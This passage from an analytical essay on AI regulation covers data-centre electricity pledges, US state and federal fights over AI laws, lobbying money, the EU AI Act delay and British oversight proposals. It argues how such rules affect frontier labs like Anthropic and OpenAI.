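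The industry has tried to prevent this with another promise. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" that new data centres would not raise household electricity prices, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). Anthropic has separately pledged to cover price increases. Households can check this promise against their bills, though it may be hard to prove what caused a given rise.

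Amodei thinks the hostility to data centres is "largely a symbol or outlet" for worries about jobs and the economy. If he is right, cheap electricity won't end it. But the Annenberg survey suggested that many residents object to the data centres themselves, whatever they think of AI.

### The states against Washington

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, all with Anthropic's support. The laws mostly require transparency, so they restrict labs somewhat but still let them decide which models to build.

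The federal government has spent more effort on stopping state laws than on writing its own. Its boldest attempt failed in the summer of 2025, when the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, K-12 Dive reported. Trump then issued an executive order calling for a single national policy, and the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Administration officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills, according to an Axios report that Platformer cites.

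Some Republicans disagree. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has argued against blocking state laws, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has attacked unrestrained AI development (Bracy). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create federal rules for AI but temporarily suspend certain state laws. A lab could gain or lose from that trade, but the industry would have more freedom if Congress replaced several state laws with one weaker federal law.

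AI companies and their investors have paid to influence the people who will decide whether to regulate AI. In August 2025, Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. People who felt sure of keeping their freedom from regulation would be unlikely to spend so much defending it. Because the money went to both sides, no result in the 2026 elections could be a defeat for the whole industry.

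### Delay in Europe, principles in Britain

The European Union has given companies more time to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Many of them concern uses such as hiring and lending. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so the delay helps the labs' business customers more than the labs themselves. The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images, which suggests that European politicians still act quickly when a harm is easy to see.

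On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI law, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The labs keep their freedom from regulation until other countries sign up.

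Trump's position still matters most, and it has moved back and forth. Early in November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations…* (November 2026).

### Rules gained and rules avoided

| Measure | Could a lab ignore it? | Effect on the labs' freedom |
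|---|---|---|
| June export controls | No | A severe loss for one lab, for 18 days |
| Federal review before release | Yes on paper, but at some risk | A partial loss |
| White House Accord | Yes, with damage to its reputation | Almost none |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | No | A small loss, mostly of secrecy |
| Local data-centre moratoria | No, but it can build elsewhere | A loss over where and when to build |
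| Draft bills in Congress and British proposals | They are not in force | None yet |
| Federal action against state laws | Not applicable | A gain where it succeeds |
| Europe's delay for high-risk systems | Not applicable | A gain until late 2027 or 2028 |

The labs have less freedom than they had at the start of 2025, when Trump had just abolished review before release. Most of the new limits are informal. A lab now has to consider what officials will think of a new model, and they can take the model away in a few hours. But at the end of November 2026, Amodei was still asking Congress to give the government the power to block models, as he had proposed in June. A frontier lab could still train a more capable model without anyone's permission.

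Informal control may be worse for a company than a strict law. Under a law, a lab can know in advance what it must do, budget for it and go to court if officials overstep. The labs have few rules to follow but can't rely on that freedom. David Linthicum, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, expected Anthropic to settle with the government and then face the same problem "in six weeks". He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

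### What Anthropic told investors about its politics

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The political risks it listed also include nationalisation and "significant reputational harm" from the Pentagon dispute, however the courts rule, as Nolan reported. Customers might delay buying from Anthropic or demand extra contractual protection.

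Even allowing for lawyers' caution, this comes close to the petard argument in the company's own words. The important word is "disproportionate". Anthropic has asked for regulation for years, so its main fear must be harsher treatment than its rivals get, rather than more regulation.

### When a rule costs its supporters nothing

A rule can reduce a company's freedom without hurting the company. Suppose a careful lab already spends $500 million a year on safety tests and a careless rival spends $100 million. A law that requires $500 million of testing a year costs the careful lab nothing extra and its rival another $400 million. The careful lab has lost the right to cut its testing budget, but it didn't want to cut it, and it no longer has to worry that the rival will undercut it.

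Delaying a new model for a 30-day review also hurts a lab much less if every rival has to do the same, which is one reason a company might ask the government to require the review.

This also explains why critics suspect regulatory capture. But such a rule can still be a good one if the tests prevent disasters.

Counting new AI laws is a misleading way to test the petard argument, because the same law could fulfil one company's promise and turn another's against it. Anthropic supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, so they are poor evidence that its promises backfired. Bores described OpenAI lobbying against compulsory audits, so a law requiring them would be a defeat for OpenAI, especially if the law's supporters quoted Altman's warnings.

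The June controls hurt Anthropic because for two weeks they applied only to its models, while OpenAI and Google could keep selling theirs. Amodei had asked for a rule that treated every lab alike. He has the most to lose if Congress gives the government the power he wants without the protections against favouritism.
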